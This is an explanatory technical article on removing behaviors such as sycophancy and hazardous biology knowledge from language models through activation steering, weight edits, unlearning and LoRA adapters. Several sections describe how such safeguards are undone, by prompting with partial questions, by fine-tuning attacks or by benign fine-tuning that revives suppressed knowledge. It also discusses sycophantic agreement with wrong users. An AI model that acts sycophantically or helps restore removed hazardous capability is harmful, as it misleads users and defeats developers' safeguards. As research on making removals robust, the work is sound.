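# Removing a behavior from a language model through its activations, its weights or its training gradients

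## What is being removed, and the three places where a model can be changed

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes the probability of each possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). It learns to do this from enormous amounts of text, and its developer can't fully control what else it learns in the process. A finished model may agree with users who are wrong, or contain detailed information about making viruses more transmissible. Training a new model on cleaner data might keep out the information about viruses, but retraining is too expensive to repeat for every problem. Researchers therefore look for ways to remove a specific behavior or piece of knowledge from an existing model, or to prevent the model from acquiring it during the next round of training, while leaving the rest of the model unchanged.

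Researchers can intervene in three places. Activation steering changes the numbers that the model computes while it runs. Weight editing changes the numbers stored in the model's file, and unlearning changes them through further training. Gradient routing acts on the training signal to control which stored numbers each training example can alter.

### One token through one layer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of similar layers. Take the prompt "The capital of France is" and follow its last token. The model starts by looking up a vector for "is", a list of numbers with hundreds of entries in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. Each layer then makes two additions to that vector. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, gives them as follows, leaving out a normalization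 step:

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$

$$h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the output of the layer below. The first addition, attention, moves information between tokens. At "is", for example, the layer might give heavy weight to "capital" and "France" and add a vector computed from them. The second addition comes from a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token's vector separately. It computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$, where $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by one more matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, and "Paris" should score highest.

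Because the layers only add, the final vector is the starting vector plus the output of every layer. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. They treat it as a channel between layers, in which whatever one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them adds something that cancels it. They studied toy models with at most two layers and no MLPs, but this is now a common way to describe full-size transformers, and much of the work on changing activations relies on it. If a behavior corresponds to a direction in the stream, a developer can add or subtract along that direction. But one direction may not capture the whole behavior. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that finding a direction that steers a model toward or away from refusing requests does not rule out other representations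 of refusal elsewhere in the model.

In the MLP formula, $W_1$, $W_2$, $b_1$ and $b_2$ are weights, which are the same for every prompt. Together with the attention matrices and the token vectors, they make up the file that a developer stores or publishes. The vectors $h_\ell$ are activations. The model computes each one for a single token in a single run, and they change with the prompt.

Gradients exist only during training. The developer shows the model a text that continues with "Paris" and computes a loss, $L = -\log p(\text{Paris})$, which is large when the model gave the right token a low probability. Working backward through the layers then yields, for every weight, how much the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. This list of derivatives is the gradient. The training program moves each weight a small step against it,

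$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L,$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights and $\eta$ for the step size, and goes on to the next batch of text. Fine-tuning is the same process applied to a finished model with a smaller, more specialized set of texts.

How long a change lasts depends on whether it is made through the activations, the weights or the training gradients. Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi (2026), in *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance*, sort 48 ways of adapting a trained model, partly by persistence. They class activation steering as transient because it leaves the weights untouched and its effect ends with the session. Gradient training and direct weight edits both alter the stored weights. A provider can save a steering vector and apply it to every conversation, but the change is then part of the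 provider's system, so a person who copies only the weights gets the original model.

### LoRA adapters

Ordinary training takes a great deal of memory, because common optimizers keep running averages of the gradient and of its square for every weight they train. *LoRA* (2021) introduced a cheaper way that many of the experiments on removal now use. It freezes the original matrix $W_0$ and trains a small addition to it:

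$$W = W_0 + BA$$

$B$ is tall and narrow, $A$ is short and wide, and the dimension they share, the rank $r$, is small. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) explains that a matrix with $n_{\text{in}}$ inputs and $n_{\text{out}}$ outputs therefore has only $r(n_{\text{in}} + n_{\text{out}})$ trainable numbers instead of $n_{\text{in}} n_{\text{out}}$. With 4,096 inputs, 4,096 outputs and a rank of 8, that is 65,536 instead of about 16.8 million. The trained pair is a LoRA adapter. The developer can keep it in a separate file or add it into $W_0$, after which the model runs at its original speed.

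If a separate adapter performs the removal, anyone who has the files can run the model without it. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning methods, argues that LoRA cannot truly erase anything, because the base weights stay frozen. That is right for an adapter kept in its own file. Once the developer merges the adapter into the base weights, the stored matrix changes, and whether the old knowledge survives in it has to be tested.

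### Tendencies, skills and facts

Sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, is a tendency. The model can give the honest answer and often doesn't. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, argue that tendencies need different mathematics from skills. For a skill, more is always better, so the usual model of success on a task is a single rising curve, $\sigma(a(\theta - b))$. In this formula $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\theta$ the model's level of skill, $b$ the difficulty of the task and $a$ the steepness of the curve. For a tendency they multiply a rising curve by a falling one,

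$$P(\text{success}) \propto \sigma(a(\theta - b_l))\,\sigma(a(b_u - \theta)),$$

so that $\theta$, now the strength of the tendency, does best between a lower limit $b_l$ and an upper limit $b_u$. One of their examples is a system with a liking for red that must pick the fuller of two pots. If the red pot holds \$100 and the blue one \$101, even a slight preference for red spoils the choice. If the blue pot holds \$200, a much stronger preference does no harm.

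Their experiments covered color preference, risk aversion, extraversion and the habit of speaking with authority about things one doesn't know, but not sycophancy. The same pattern probably applies there. A model with its agreeableness turned all the way down would also contradict users who are right, yet it would look like a complete success if judged by a count of its sycophantic answers.

A model can also lack certain facts and still have the skill to read and use them. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after filtering out documents on biology that could be used for both medicine and weapons. The filtered models did badly on questions about that material, but they answered well when the prompt included a paper's abstract containing the answer. Conversely, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Open Problems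 in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that a model may rebuild a dangerous capability by recombining harmless knowledge that nobody thought to remove.

### Suppression and removal

Suppose a model can recite a song, and the developer trains it to reply that it doesn't know the words. A user who asks for the lyrics gets that reply, but another user who types the first line and asks the model to continue gets the rest. The song has only been suppressed, because it is still in the weights and training has just blocked the usual way of getting it. It is still only suppressed if no prompt works but an hour of training on other songs brings the words back. If the song had been removed, getting it back would mean teaching it to the model again, with about as much training as a model that had never seen it would need.

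Real cases resemble the invented one. *SoK* describes an experiment on a model that had unlearned the answers in a question-answering benchmark. The model typically made up a wrong answer when asked one of the questions in full, but could still produce the right answer when given only part of the same question.

Researchers draw the line between removal and suppression in different places. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) counts knowledge as erased when no prompt, password or trigger recovers it, but acknowledges that light fine-tuning may still bring some of it back. Under the stricter meaning of removal, some of what that paper calls erasure is suppression. *Position* (2026), which argues that researchers overuse the term "machine unlearning", proposes the strictest test, which is that the unlearned model should be at least approximately indistinguishable from one retrained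 without the unwanted data. The model must therefore also lose any useful ability that came from that data. If virology papers made a model better at answering questions about vaccines, unlearning those papers must make it worse at answering them, and a method that preserves the vaccine answers does not count as unlearning under this test.

That definition suits a legal request to delete someone's records. It fits less well when a developer wants to remove hazardous knowledge but keep knowledge about vaccines. The retrained model is still hard to improve on as a standard for comparison, and the filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues built are close to being retrained models of this kind. They withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on the missing material, about 300 million tokens, whereas earlier safeguards added to finished models had consistently failed within several hundred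 steps or fewer. The tests differ in their details, but those differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

### The forget set and the retain set

A developer has to show a training algorithm what to take out. The forget set is the data that represent what the model should lose, and the retain set represents what it should keep. The usual objective combines the two,

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_f + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_r,$$

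with $\mathcal{L}_f$ falling as the model gets worse on the forget set, $\mathcal{L}_r$ rising if it gets worse on the retain set, and $\lambda$ setting the balance.

The results of unlearning depend heavily on who picks the examples to forget, and how. A songwriter may ask a company to stop its model reproducing a song without knowing which documents, quotations and near-copies in a trillion-token corpus the model learned the words from. Jha, Allouah and Khatua (2026), in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, built a benchmark around such requests for songs and books. Searching the corpus for matching words or exact passages often produced forget sets that suppressed the text only weakly. A selection method that took the evaluation into account almost completely stopped models from reproducing the requested passages, but it also damaged content nobody had asked to remove and, in some models,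 reduced general ability.

### What experiments measure

Researchers commonly measure a tendency as a rate, by running the model on prompts that invite the behavior and counting how often it appears. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues point out that this rate depends on the mix of prompts and can reflect skill as well as tendency. A model that accepts a user's wrong answer to a hard problem may be flattering the user, or it may be unable to solve the problem.

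To measure whether a model has forgotten some text, researchers often report its loss on that text, called the forget set. This is the same $-\log p$ as in training, averaged over tokens. A higher loss means the model predicts the text less well, but a model that produces gibberish also has a high loss, so the sensible target is the loss of a comparable model that never saw the text.

The standard test for hazardous knowledge is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*. Its questions cover biology, computer security and chemistry, and each has four possible answers, so guessing scores about 25%. To avoid publishing anything dangerous, the experts who wrote the questions asked about precursors, neighbors and components of the hazardous knowledge. According to Li and colleagues, a model with a low score probably lacks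 knowledge it would need to help an attacker, but a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows.

Even factual knowledge is hard to measure with multiple-choice questions. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part of WMDP. They therefore used a subset of 868 questions, leaving out those that three other models all answered correctly from the options alone. They also used a second set of 1,076 questions, in which each answer is scored separately and the model never sees the options together. A score in the thirties or forties on the full biology set might reflect leftover knowledge or just test-taking.

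Most papers use MMLU, a general-knowledge test with 57 subjects, to check what else a removal has damaged. The average score can hide damage in subjects close to the target, where damage is most likely. O'Brien and colleagues therefore reported high school and college biology separately from the 53 subjects that have little to do with biology.

Researchers cannot distinguish suppression from removal by measuring any of these scores once on the finished model. To do so, they run a fine-tuning attack, which is further training meant to recover the lost capability, and then repeat the test. The result means little without knowing how much compute the attack used. The attack that O'Brien and colleagues ran took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, which a small group could easily manage.

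### Who is trying to get it back

A removal that is robust against one person may be worthless against another, depending on what each can do to the model.

Most users can only write prompts. They can rephrase a question or put worked examples before it, as O'Brien and colleagues did with 16 question-and-answer pairs, but they can't change the weights, which stay on the provider's computers.

Some customers can also fine-tune the model through a provider's service, choosing the training data but never seeing the weights. The provider can run an unlearning method after the customer's training and before it serves the result, an advantage that Li and colleagues build on.

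Anyone who has the weights, whether the developer published them or someone stole them, can train the model on anything, alter its activations or detach an adapter, and nobody can recall the copies. Tamper resistance is how much of this modification a safeguard withstands. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) relates the depth of forgetting to the kind of access people have. Suppressing a behavior works against people who can only send ordinary prompts, but only true forgetting, which the survey calls an open challenge, would work against someone with the weights.

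A removal may also have to survive later training by people who mean no harm, such as the developer's next update or a customer adapting the model to company documents. This is not always the mildest test. O'Brien and colleagues tried circuit breaking, which trains LoRA adapters so that hazardous text no longer produces the activations it used to. It resisted prompts with worked examples better than filtering the data did. But it quickly stopped working after fine-tuning on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles with no special connection to biology, while the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology did not change. A customer who did the same fine-tuning would have no reason to suspect that the hazardous knowledge had come back.

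## When an activation change, a weight change and a gradient step are the same operation

Most of a transformer's weights are in linear layers. A linear layer takes a vector $z$ and computes $Wz + b$, where $W$ is a matrix and $b$ is a fixed bias vector. A developer can change the layer's output after the layer computes it, which is activation steering, or change $W$ and $b$ beforehand. For some changes, both methods give identical model outputs on every prompt. A training step also changes $W$, and that change has a simple form that is easy to compare with steering.

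### Directional ablation as a weight edit

Let $d$ be a direction of length 1 in the residual stream that goes with an unwanted behavior. Researchers usually find one by comparing activations on prompts that do and don't bring the behavior out. Directional ablation removes the part of each activation that lies along $d$:

$$h' = h - d(d^\top h)$$

The dot product $d^\top h$ is a single number that measures how far $h$ extends along $d$, and the formula subtracts exactly that much.

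Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, derive a version that needs no intervention at run time. Suppose the model adds the output $Wz$ to the residual stream. Ablating that output gives

$$Wz - d(d^\top Wz) = (W - dd^\top W)z,$$

so storing $W' = W - dd^\top W$ in place of $W$ has the same effect. The developer has to edit every matrix whose output goes into the stream, which means the token vectors and the last matrix of each attention step and each MLP. Any bias in those layers needs the same treatment. The stream is the sum of these outputs, so if none of them has a component along $d$, the sum has none either. The edited model then computes what the original would compute if someone ablated $d$ after every addition. This is embedded steering. Multiplying $dd^\top W$ by a number between 0 and 1 weakens the behavior instead of removing it.

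The match is exact only under certain conditions. Ablating $d$ at only one layer can't be folded into that layer's matrices, because the stream also carries everything that earlier layers added, which passes the layer without going through any matrix. *WAQS* (Zhu and Khalili, 2026) gives this as the main limit on its folding method. Normalization in some models can also break the match. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) used Gemma 3, which normalizes the output of each MLP before adding it to the stream. Normalization multiplies each coordinate by its own learned factor, which can put back some of the component along $d$.

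### Adding a fixed vector as a change of bias

The simplest kind of steering adds a vector $v$ with some strength $m$:

$$(Wz + b) + mv = Wz + (b + mv)$$

This is a change of bias, and no change to $W$ alone can replace it. A matrix $\Delta W$ would have to satisfy $\Delta W z = mv$ for every $z$, but doubling $z$ doubles the left side and leaves the right side unchanged. Glass and colleagues write that a constant offset can't be absorbed into weights. That is true of weight matrices, but a bias is also a stored parameter, so a developer can still store the vector in the model as a bias. Many current models, including the Llama family, have no biases in the relevant layers, so the developer has to add one, and the software that runs the model has to support it.

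Zhu and Khalili give a general rule: a steering operation folds into a linear layer exactly when it is affine, that is, of the form $Mx + c$ for a fixed matrix $M$ and a fixed vector $c$. The layer's weights $W$ become $MW$ and its bias $b$ becomes $Mb + c$. For ablation, $M = I - dd^\top$ and $c = 0$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. For adding a fixed vector, $M = I$ and $c = mv$. A rule such as "subtract $v$ only if $d^\top h$ is above 5" isn't affine, so it has to stay a run-time operation.

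### One gradient step as a rank-one edit

Now suppose the developer trains the layer $y = Wx$ on one token. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the output $y$. Raising the weight $W_{ij}$ by a small amount raises $y_i$ by that amount times $x_j$, so the loss changes at the rate $g_i x_j$. The gradient for the whole matrix is therefore $gx^\top$, and a step of size $\eta$ makes the change

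$$\Delta W = -\eta\, g x^\top.$$

Every column of this matrix is a multiple of $g$, which is what it means for the edit to have rank one. On a different input $x'$ the output moves by

$$\Delta W x' = -\eta\, g\,(x \cdot x').$$

So one training step steers the layer's output along a fixed direction, $-g$, with a strength that depends on how closely the new input resembles the training input. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) notes that the gradient for a batch of text is a sum of such terms, one for each token.

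The layer's output does not change for an input at right angles to every training input. *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning* (2021) uses this fact to train networks on new tasks without degrading their performance on old ones. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020) uses the related fact that, within a linear layer, the dot product of two examples' gradients is $(g \cdot g')(x \cdot x')$, where $g'$ is the output gradient for the other example. Multiplying this product by $-\eta$ gives the approximate change in the other example's loss. A step meant to remove virology will therefore do little harm to vaccine questions at this layer if either $g \cdot g'$ or $x \cdot x'$ is close to zero.

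The formula describes one layer and one step of plain gradient descent. In practice, training changes all the layers together, so $x'$ changes too. Common optimizers also rescale each weight's update separately, so the edit usually no longer has rank one.

A LoRA adapter has the same structure by design. Its update $BA$ adds $r$ terms of the form $v(c^\top x)$ to the layer's output, where $v$ is a column of $B$ and $c^\top$ is the corresponding row of $A$. *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) treats $v$ as a steering direction and $c^\top x$ as its strength on input $x$. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) similarly describes a rank-one adapter for image generators as a steering vector whose strength depends on the input.

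### The three operations with numbers

Suppose activations have two coordinates and $d = (1,0)$. For the gradient step, $W$ starts as the identity matrix, so the layer at first returns its input unchanged. We then train it for one step with $x = g = (1,0)$ and $\eta = 0.5$.

| Activation | Ablate $d$ | Subtract $3d$ | After the gradient step |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | (0, 4) | (0, 4) | (1.5, 4) |
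| (1, 4) | (0, 4) | (−2, 4) | (0.5, 4) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (−3, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (−2, 1) | (0.5, 1) |

Ablation and subtraction give the same result on (3, 4) because its component along $d$ is exactly $3d$. On (1, 4), subtraction removes too much, and it changes the component of (0, 1) along $d$ from 0 to −3. The gradient step leaves (0, 1) unchanged and moves the first coordinate for (1, 1) by −0.5.

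In this example the gradient step is a half-strength ablation, and with $\eta = 1$ it would be a complete one. For other matrices too, the ablation edit $-dd^\top W$ equals $-d(W^\top d)^\top$, which is the step plain gradient descent would take with $\eta = 1$, output gradient $d$ and input $W^\top d$. Real training data will rarely produce that exact pair, so fine-tuning a model against a behavior usually isn't the same as ablating a direction.

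### One formula, and similar curves

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, write steering, LoRA and the fine-tuning of a single layer as one formula:

$$h_{i+1} = (W + m_1\Delta W)h_i + (b + m_2\Delta b)$$

Fine-tuning can change both the matrix and the bias, LoRA sets $\Delta W = BA$ and leaves the bias unchanged, and steering changes only the bias. After training, a researcher can strengthen, weaken or reverse any of these changes with the multipliers.

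By itself this is bookkeeping, and it doesn't tell us whether models respond to the three kinds of change in the same way. To find out, they varied the multiplier on two models, changing layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-IT and layer 14 of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. The tasks covered psychopathic personality traits, power-seeking and ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark for steering. Each prompt $q$ came with a pair of answers, $A_p$ showing the concept and $A_n$ showing its opposite, such as a glowing and a scathing restaurant review. They measured the model's preference between the two as

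$$\log\frac{P(A_p \mid q)}{P(A_n \mid q)}$$

and its utility, meaning its ability to give a coherent and relevant answer of either kind, as

$$\log\frac{s}{1 - s}, \qquad \text{where } s = P(A_p \mid q) + P(A_n \mid q).$$

The curves had similar shapes for all three kinds of change on both models. Preference rose roughly in a straight line while the multiplier was small, then leveled off. Utility was highest when the multiplier was near zero and fell as it grew in either direction. At least on these tasks, making a change in the weights instead of the activations didn't prevent large multipliers from reducing utility. The method of finding the change still mattered a great deal. On Gemma's psychopathy task, where the unmodified model scored 50%, a steering vector computed as a difference of average activations reached 53% and one trained by ordinary fine-tuning reached 97%.

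Xu and colleagues explain the curves by supposing that a model's activations normally stay within a limited region, which they call a manifold, and that the later layers have learned to handle activations from that region. A small push keeps the activation inside or near the region, while a large push moves it outside, and the later layers then produce poor text. Xu and colleagues model this with a factor $D(m)$ that shrinks as the activation moves away from the region. Preference follows $(\alpha m + \beta)D(m) + c$, and utility follows the same expression without the $\alpha m$ term and with its own constants. Fitted to the measurements, these curves explained more than 95% of the variation in most cases, though only 70% in one. This fit gives the explanation only limited support, because $D(m)$ has three adjustable numbers for positive $m$ and three more for negative $m$, and a curve that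 flexible could fit many smooth bends with other causes.

The analysis also assumes that preference and utility are independent, so that $P(A_p \mid q)$ is the probability of giving a valid answer times the probability of leaning toward the concept. This equation holds for any two answer probabilities, because utility is defined as their sum and preference as the way they divide that sum. But interpreting these quantities as utility and preference can be wrong. Suppose steering changes the probabilities of the good and bad reviews from 0.02 and 0.06 to 0.03 and 0.01. Measured utility falls by half, from 0.08 to 0.04, but the model is no less useful if the missing probability went to other favorable reviews that are just as well written. The two answers in a pair may also differ in quality.

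Xu and colleagues' model of the curves assumes independence in the stronger sense, that pushing along the preference direction has almost no direct effect on utility. This is an empirical claim, and they also report that utility sometimes rises slightly when the multiplier moves away from zero. They suggest that the unmodified activation may not lie exactly in the best region, but a direct effect of the steering direction would look much the same. Independence is especially doubtful for sycophancy, because whether a model should agree with a user depends on whether the user is right.

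### How much of fine-tuning steering can reproduce

The shared formula makes steering a special case of a weight change, but it leaves open how much of ordinary fine-tuning steering can imitate. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, work this out for the kind of MLP in most current models,

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = W_d\,u, \qquad u = \phi(W_g h) \odot W_u h,$$

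where $\phi$ is a nonlinear function and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Steering the input by $\Delta h$ changes $W_g h$ by $W_g \Delta h$. Fine-tuning $W_g$ changes it by $(\Delta W_g)h$. The same goes for $W_u$, and if the changes are small enough to ignore their squares and products, both kinds of change then pass through the rest of the MLP in the same way. Fine-tuning has one additional term, $(\Delta W_d)u$, from the output matrix, which steering before the MLP leaves out. A single $\Delta h$ would also have to imitate the changes to $W_g$ and $W_u$ at once, and in general it can't do so exactly.

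Steering after the MLP avoids both problems because it can add the required difference directly. Adila and colleagues intervene even later, after the layer has added the MLP's output to the residual stream. In the Llama model they examined, the MLP accounted for only 40 to 70% of the size of the layer's full output.

They then trained a small rank-8 adapter at every layer, which adds $W_2 W_1 h$ to the stream, and compared it with full fine-tuning on six tests of reading, common sense, mathematics and long nested calculations. Across four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, the adapters' average accuracy was within 0.2 to 0.9% of full fine-tuning, with about 0.04% as many trained parameters. LoRA used roughly ten times as many trained parameters as the adapters. It was less accurate than the adapters on the two smallest models but slightly more accurate than full fine-tuning on the two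 largest.

This steering is much more flexible than adding a fixed vector, since $W_2 W_1 h$ is different for every token. When Adila and colleagues trained one fixed vector per layer instead, average accuracy fell 1.7 to 4.7 points short of full fine-tuning. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) found a similar pattern in mathematics, where trained steering vectors came close to full fine-tuning and LoRA usually closed the remaining gap.

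Even the flexible version can't reproduce every weight edit. Suppose a one-coordinate layer computes $x + F(x)$, where $F(x)$ equals $x$ for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. It turns 2 into 4 and leaves −2 unchanged. Fine-tuning can make the output 0 for all positive inputs, without changing it for negative ones, by reversing the sign of $F$. A linear steering adapter after the layer can only multiply the whole sum, so bringing the 4 down to 0 also brings the −2 to 0. However, the adapter can rescale $x$, which fine-tuning the output matrix can't do, so a model trained with both kinds of change can express more than a model trained with only one.

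Adila and colleagues acknowledge that their derivation is local and may not hold when the changes are large. They measured accuracy but did not study side effects thoroughly. All their tests also reward the model for gaining or improving a skill, so the small gap between steering and full fine-tuning is little evidence of how well steering would remove a behavior.

### What equal outputs leave open

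A fixed vector acts on every input in the same way, while a weight change generally depends on the input. How much this matters depends on what the model has to learn. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on tasks such as always picking the risky option, then looked at what a single-layer LoRA adapter added at 40 token positions, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage. Nearly all the added vectors lay along the same line, and steering vectors trained from scratch matched or beat the adapters on every task except one involving a hidden trigger. So for a broad tendency, a LoRA adapter may be little more than a steering vector. But when the task was to work out which city or function a code name stood for, the researchers added the vector only at the code name, so the intervention still depended on the input.

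Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, convert LoRA adapters into steering vectors and run into the same issue. The vector they derive is different for each prompt, so they average it over many prompts. Their bound on the error from treating the adapter's effect as linear grows with the square of the steering strength. Zhu and Khalili tested the effect of averaging by steering Llama-2-7B toward truthful answers with an affine rule that adapts to each activation and still folds into the weights. The rule scored 20.4% on a combined measure of truthfulness and informativeness, and replacing it with its own average direction lowered the score to 13.5%. A different fixed vector, the difference between average activations, scored 18.8%, so most of that loss came from a poor choice of fixed vector.

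Changes that produce equal outputs can also differ in how long they last and who can undo them. A provider can switch off a run-time vector for one customer or one conversation, but an embedded change stays in every copy of the weights. Anyone who knows an embedded vector can cancel it by subtracting it from the bias. Ablation loses information, since (3, 4) and (1, 4) both become (0, 4), so no one can recover what the matrix used to produce along $d$ from the edited matrix alone. But if the original weights are also public, anyone can use those instead.

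The two versions differ more after further training. In the update $-\eta gx^\top$, $g$ can have a component along $d$, so fine-tuning can write the direction back into a matrix from which the developer had removed it. Run-time ablation would delete that new component too, but neither version prevents the model from producing the behavior through other directions. Glass and colleagues found that an embedded behavior change can wear off even when fine-tuning reverses less than 1% of the weight edit. They recommend retesting the behavior after any further training, and they prefer run-time steering where it is available because the developer can compute a new vector for the newly trained model.

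## Steering activations while the model runs

A provider that wants its chat model to stop agreeing with users who are wrong can use activation steering. The provider builds a vector for sycophancy from a set of examples and uses it to change the model's activations in every conversation, without changing the stored weights.

Researchers developed the standard steering method in 2023 and 2024. In 2023, Turner and colleagues introduced activation addition, which takes the difference between a model's activations on two contrasting prompts and adds it to the activations as the model runs. Inference-time intervention, also from 2023, shifted the outputs of selected attention heads to make answers more truthful. Rimsky and colleagues then developed contrastive activation addition, which averages the difference over many pairs of prompts, and applied it to sycophancy and other traits.

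### Building the vector

The developer collects questions in which a user states an opinion, each with two possible answers. For instance, the user might write that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon and ask whether that's right, with the options (A) "Yes, you're right" and (B) "No, it isn't". The developer runs the model on the question twice, once with the letter A at the end and once with B, and records the activation at that letter. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, define the steering vector for layer $\ell$ as the average difference:

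$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(p,\,y_+,\,y_-)\in D}\left[h_\ell(p, y_+) - h_\ell(p, y_-)\right]$$

Here $D$ is the set of examples, $p$ is a question, $y_+$ is the sycophantic answer and $y_-$ is the other one. The two versions of a prompt differ only in the last letter, so whatever they share, such as the topic, cancels out. Averaging over $D$ removes most quirks of individual questions. The effect of the letters themselves cancels only if the developer makes A the sycophantic answer in half the examples and B in the other half.

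The vector also includes anything else that separates the two groups of answers. In these examples the sycophantic answer always agrees with the user, so the vector will contain agreement in general as well as unjustified agreement. The developer should also test the steered model on questions where the user is right.

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, found that a difference of means kept a fairly large share of its full effect with only a few examples per concept. Other methods keep the weights frozen and train the vector by gradient descent on example responses. Several of these needed more examples but usually steered better.

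### Choosing the layer, the tokens and the strength

Every layer has its own vector, and the developer usually picks one. Li and colleagues tested all the layers on harmless prompts at strengths of −1, 0 and 1 and looked for strong effects. For their six models, they chose layers between 44% and 75% of the way through the network. Steering probably has strong effects there because earlier layers don't yet represent the meaning of the text well, and a change made much later leaves too little computation to shape the answer.

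The developer must also choose which tokens to steer. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained vectors that make a model bring up a chosen concept. They compared steering every token in the prompt and response with steering only four prompt tokens. The table gives the models' accuracy on a condensed version of GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems.

| Accuracy on arithmetic (%) | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
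|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 79.0 | 93.0 | 97.0 |
| Concept requested in the prompt | 61.0 | 88.6 | 93.4 |
| Vector on four prompt tokens | 50.5 | 68.4 | 78.2 |
| Vector on every token | 10.7 | 8.6 | 6.6 |

Adding a steering vector at every token alters a 200-token solution 200 times, and each change can cause an error in a step that later steps depend on. If the vector is added only at four prompt tokens, it doesn't directly alter the activations of the tokens the model generates. It can still change the response, because the model attends to those four prompt tokens as it generates.

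On these long prompts, though, the four-token vectors steered better than the full version only on Qwen, and worse on the two smaller models. The influence of a few tokens may also fade over a long conversation, which matters for sycophancy because a user can press the same wrong claim many times. Bao and colleagues trained separate vectors for the two approaches and warn that a difference-of-means vector built for one can't simply be used for the other.

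Strength is the multiplier $m$ on the vector. A suitable value depends on the length of the vector and the size of the model's activations, so a value that works in one model doesn't indicate what will work in another. Developers usually try a range of values and look for one that changes the behavior without making the text incoherent.

Steering vectors that work can be very large. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, steered Qwen to put verbs into the past tense and Llama to translate English into Spanish. They also measured how much the activation at the steered layer normally changes when the prompt contains correct examples of the task instead of scrambled ones. The steering vectors that worked were 77 times as long as this natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. Vectors scaled down to the natural size had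 little effect. Copying in the natural activation at that one layer also did almost nothing.

So at least in these two cases, steering produced the right answer without recreating the model's normal state for the task. This fits Xu and colleagues' explanation that large pushes move activations out of the region that later layers can handle. Shih and colleagues chose the two settings because steering worked well there, and the ratios may be quite different in other settings.

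### Subtracting, ablating and clamping

To reduce sycophancy, the provider can subtract $mv$ from each chosen activation or ablate the direction of $v$. Both methods use a direction that the developer built from examples of the behavior.

A sparse autoencoder offers ready-made directions instead. It is a separate network that learns to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

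$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = W_d f + b_d$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. One part of the training loss pulls the reconstruction $\hat h$ toward $h$, and another keeps most entries of $f$ at zero. Each entry $f_k$ is the strength of one feature, and column $d_k$ of $W_d$ is its direction in activation space. Dictionaries often have tens of thousands of features. Researchers work out what a feature stands for by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

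Suppose one feature is active on flattery. The provider can clamp it to a fixed value $c$ by computing

$$h' = h + (c - f_k)\,d_k.$$

Clamping the feature to $c$ changes $h$ only along $d_k$ and doesn't add the autoencoder's reconstruction error. If the feature's current strength is 4, setting $c = 0$ subtracts $4d_k$. If the feature is already at zero, setting $c = 0$ changes nothing, whereas subtracting a fixed vector would still change $h$. Researchers also clamp features to high values to bring out a behavior, and this changes nearly every activation.

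Finding the right feature is difficult. Bao and colleagues point out that the developer has to search the dictionary for relevant features, and that the dictionary may not contain the concept. Sycophancy might also be spread over features for praise, apology and agreement, so clamping one would leave the others in place.

### Steering only when a condition holds

Sycophancy mostly comes up when a user has said what they think. A provider can therefore leave the model alone unless the prompt contains an opinion. The developer builds a second direction $c$, for example from the difference between average activations on prompts with and without a stated opinion, and chooses a threshold $\tau$:

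$$h' = \begin{cases} h - mv & \text{if } c^\top h > \tau \\ h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

When the condition isn't met, the model runs exactly as it would without steering. Steering therefore doesn't affect a request to translate a recipe unless the check wrongly classifies it as a prompt with an opinion. If steering lowers accuracy by 10 points wherever it is on, and the check wrongly turns it on for 2% of unrelated prompts, average accuracy on unrelated prompts falls by about 0.2 points.

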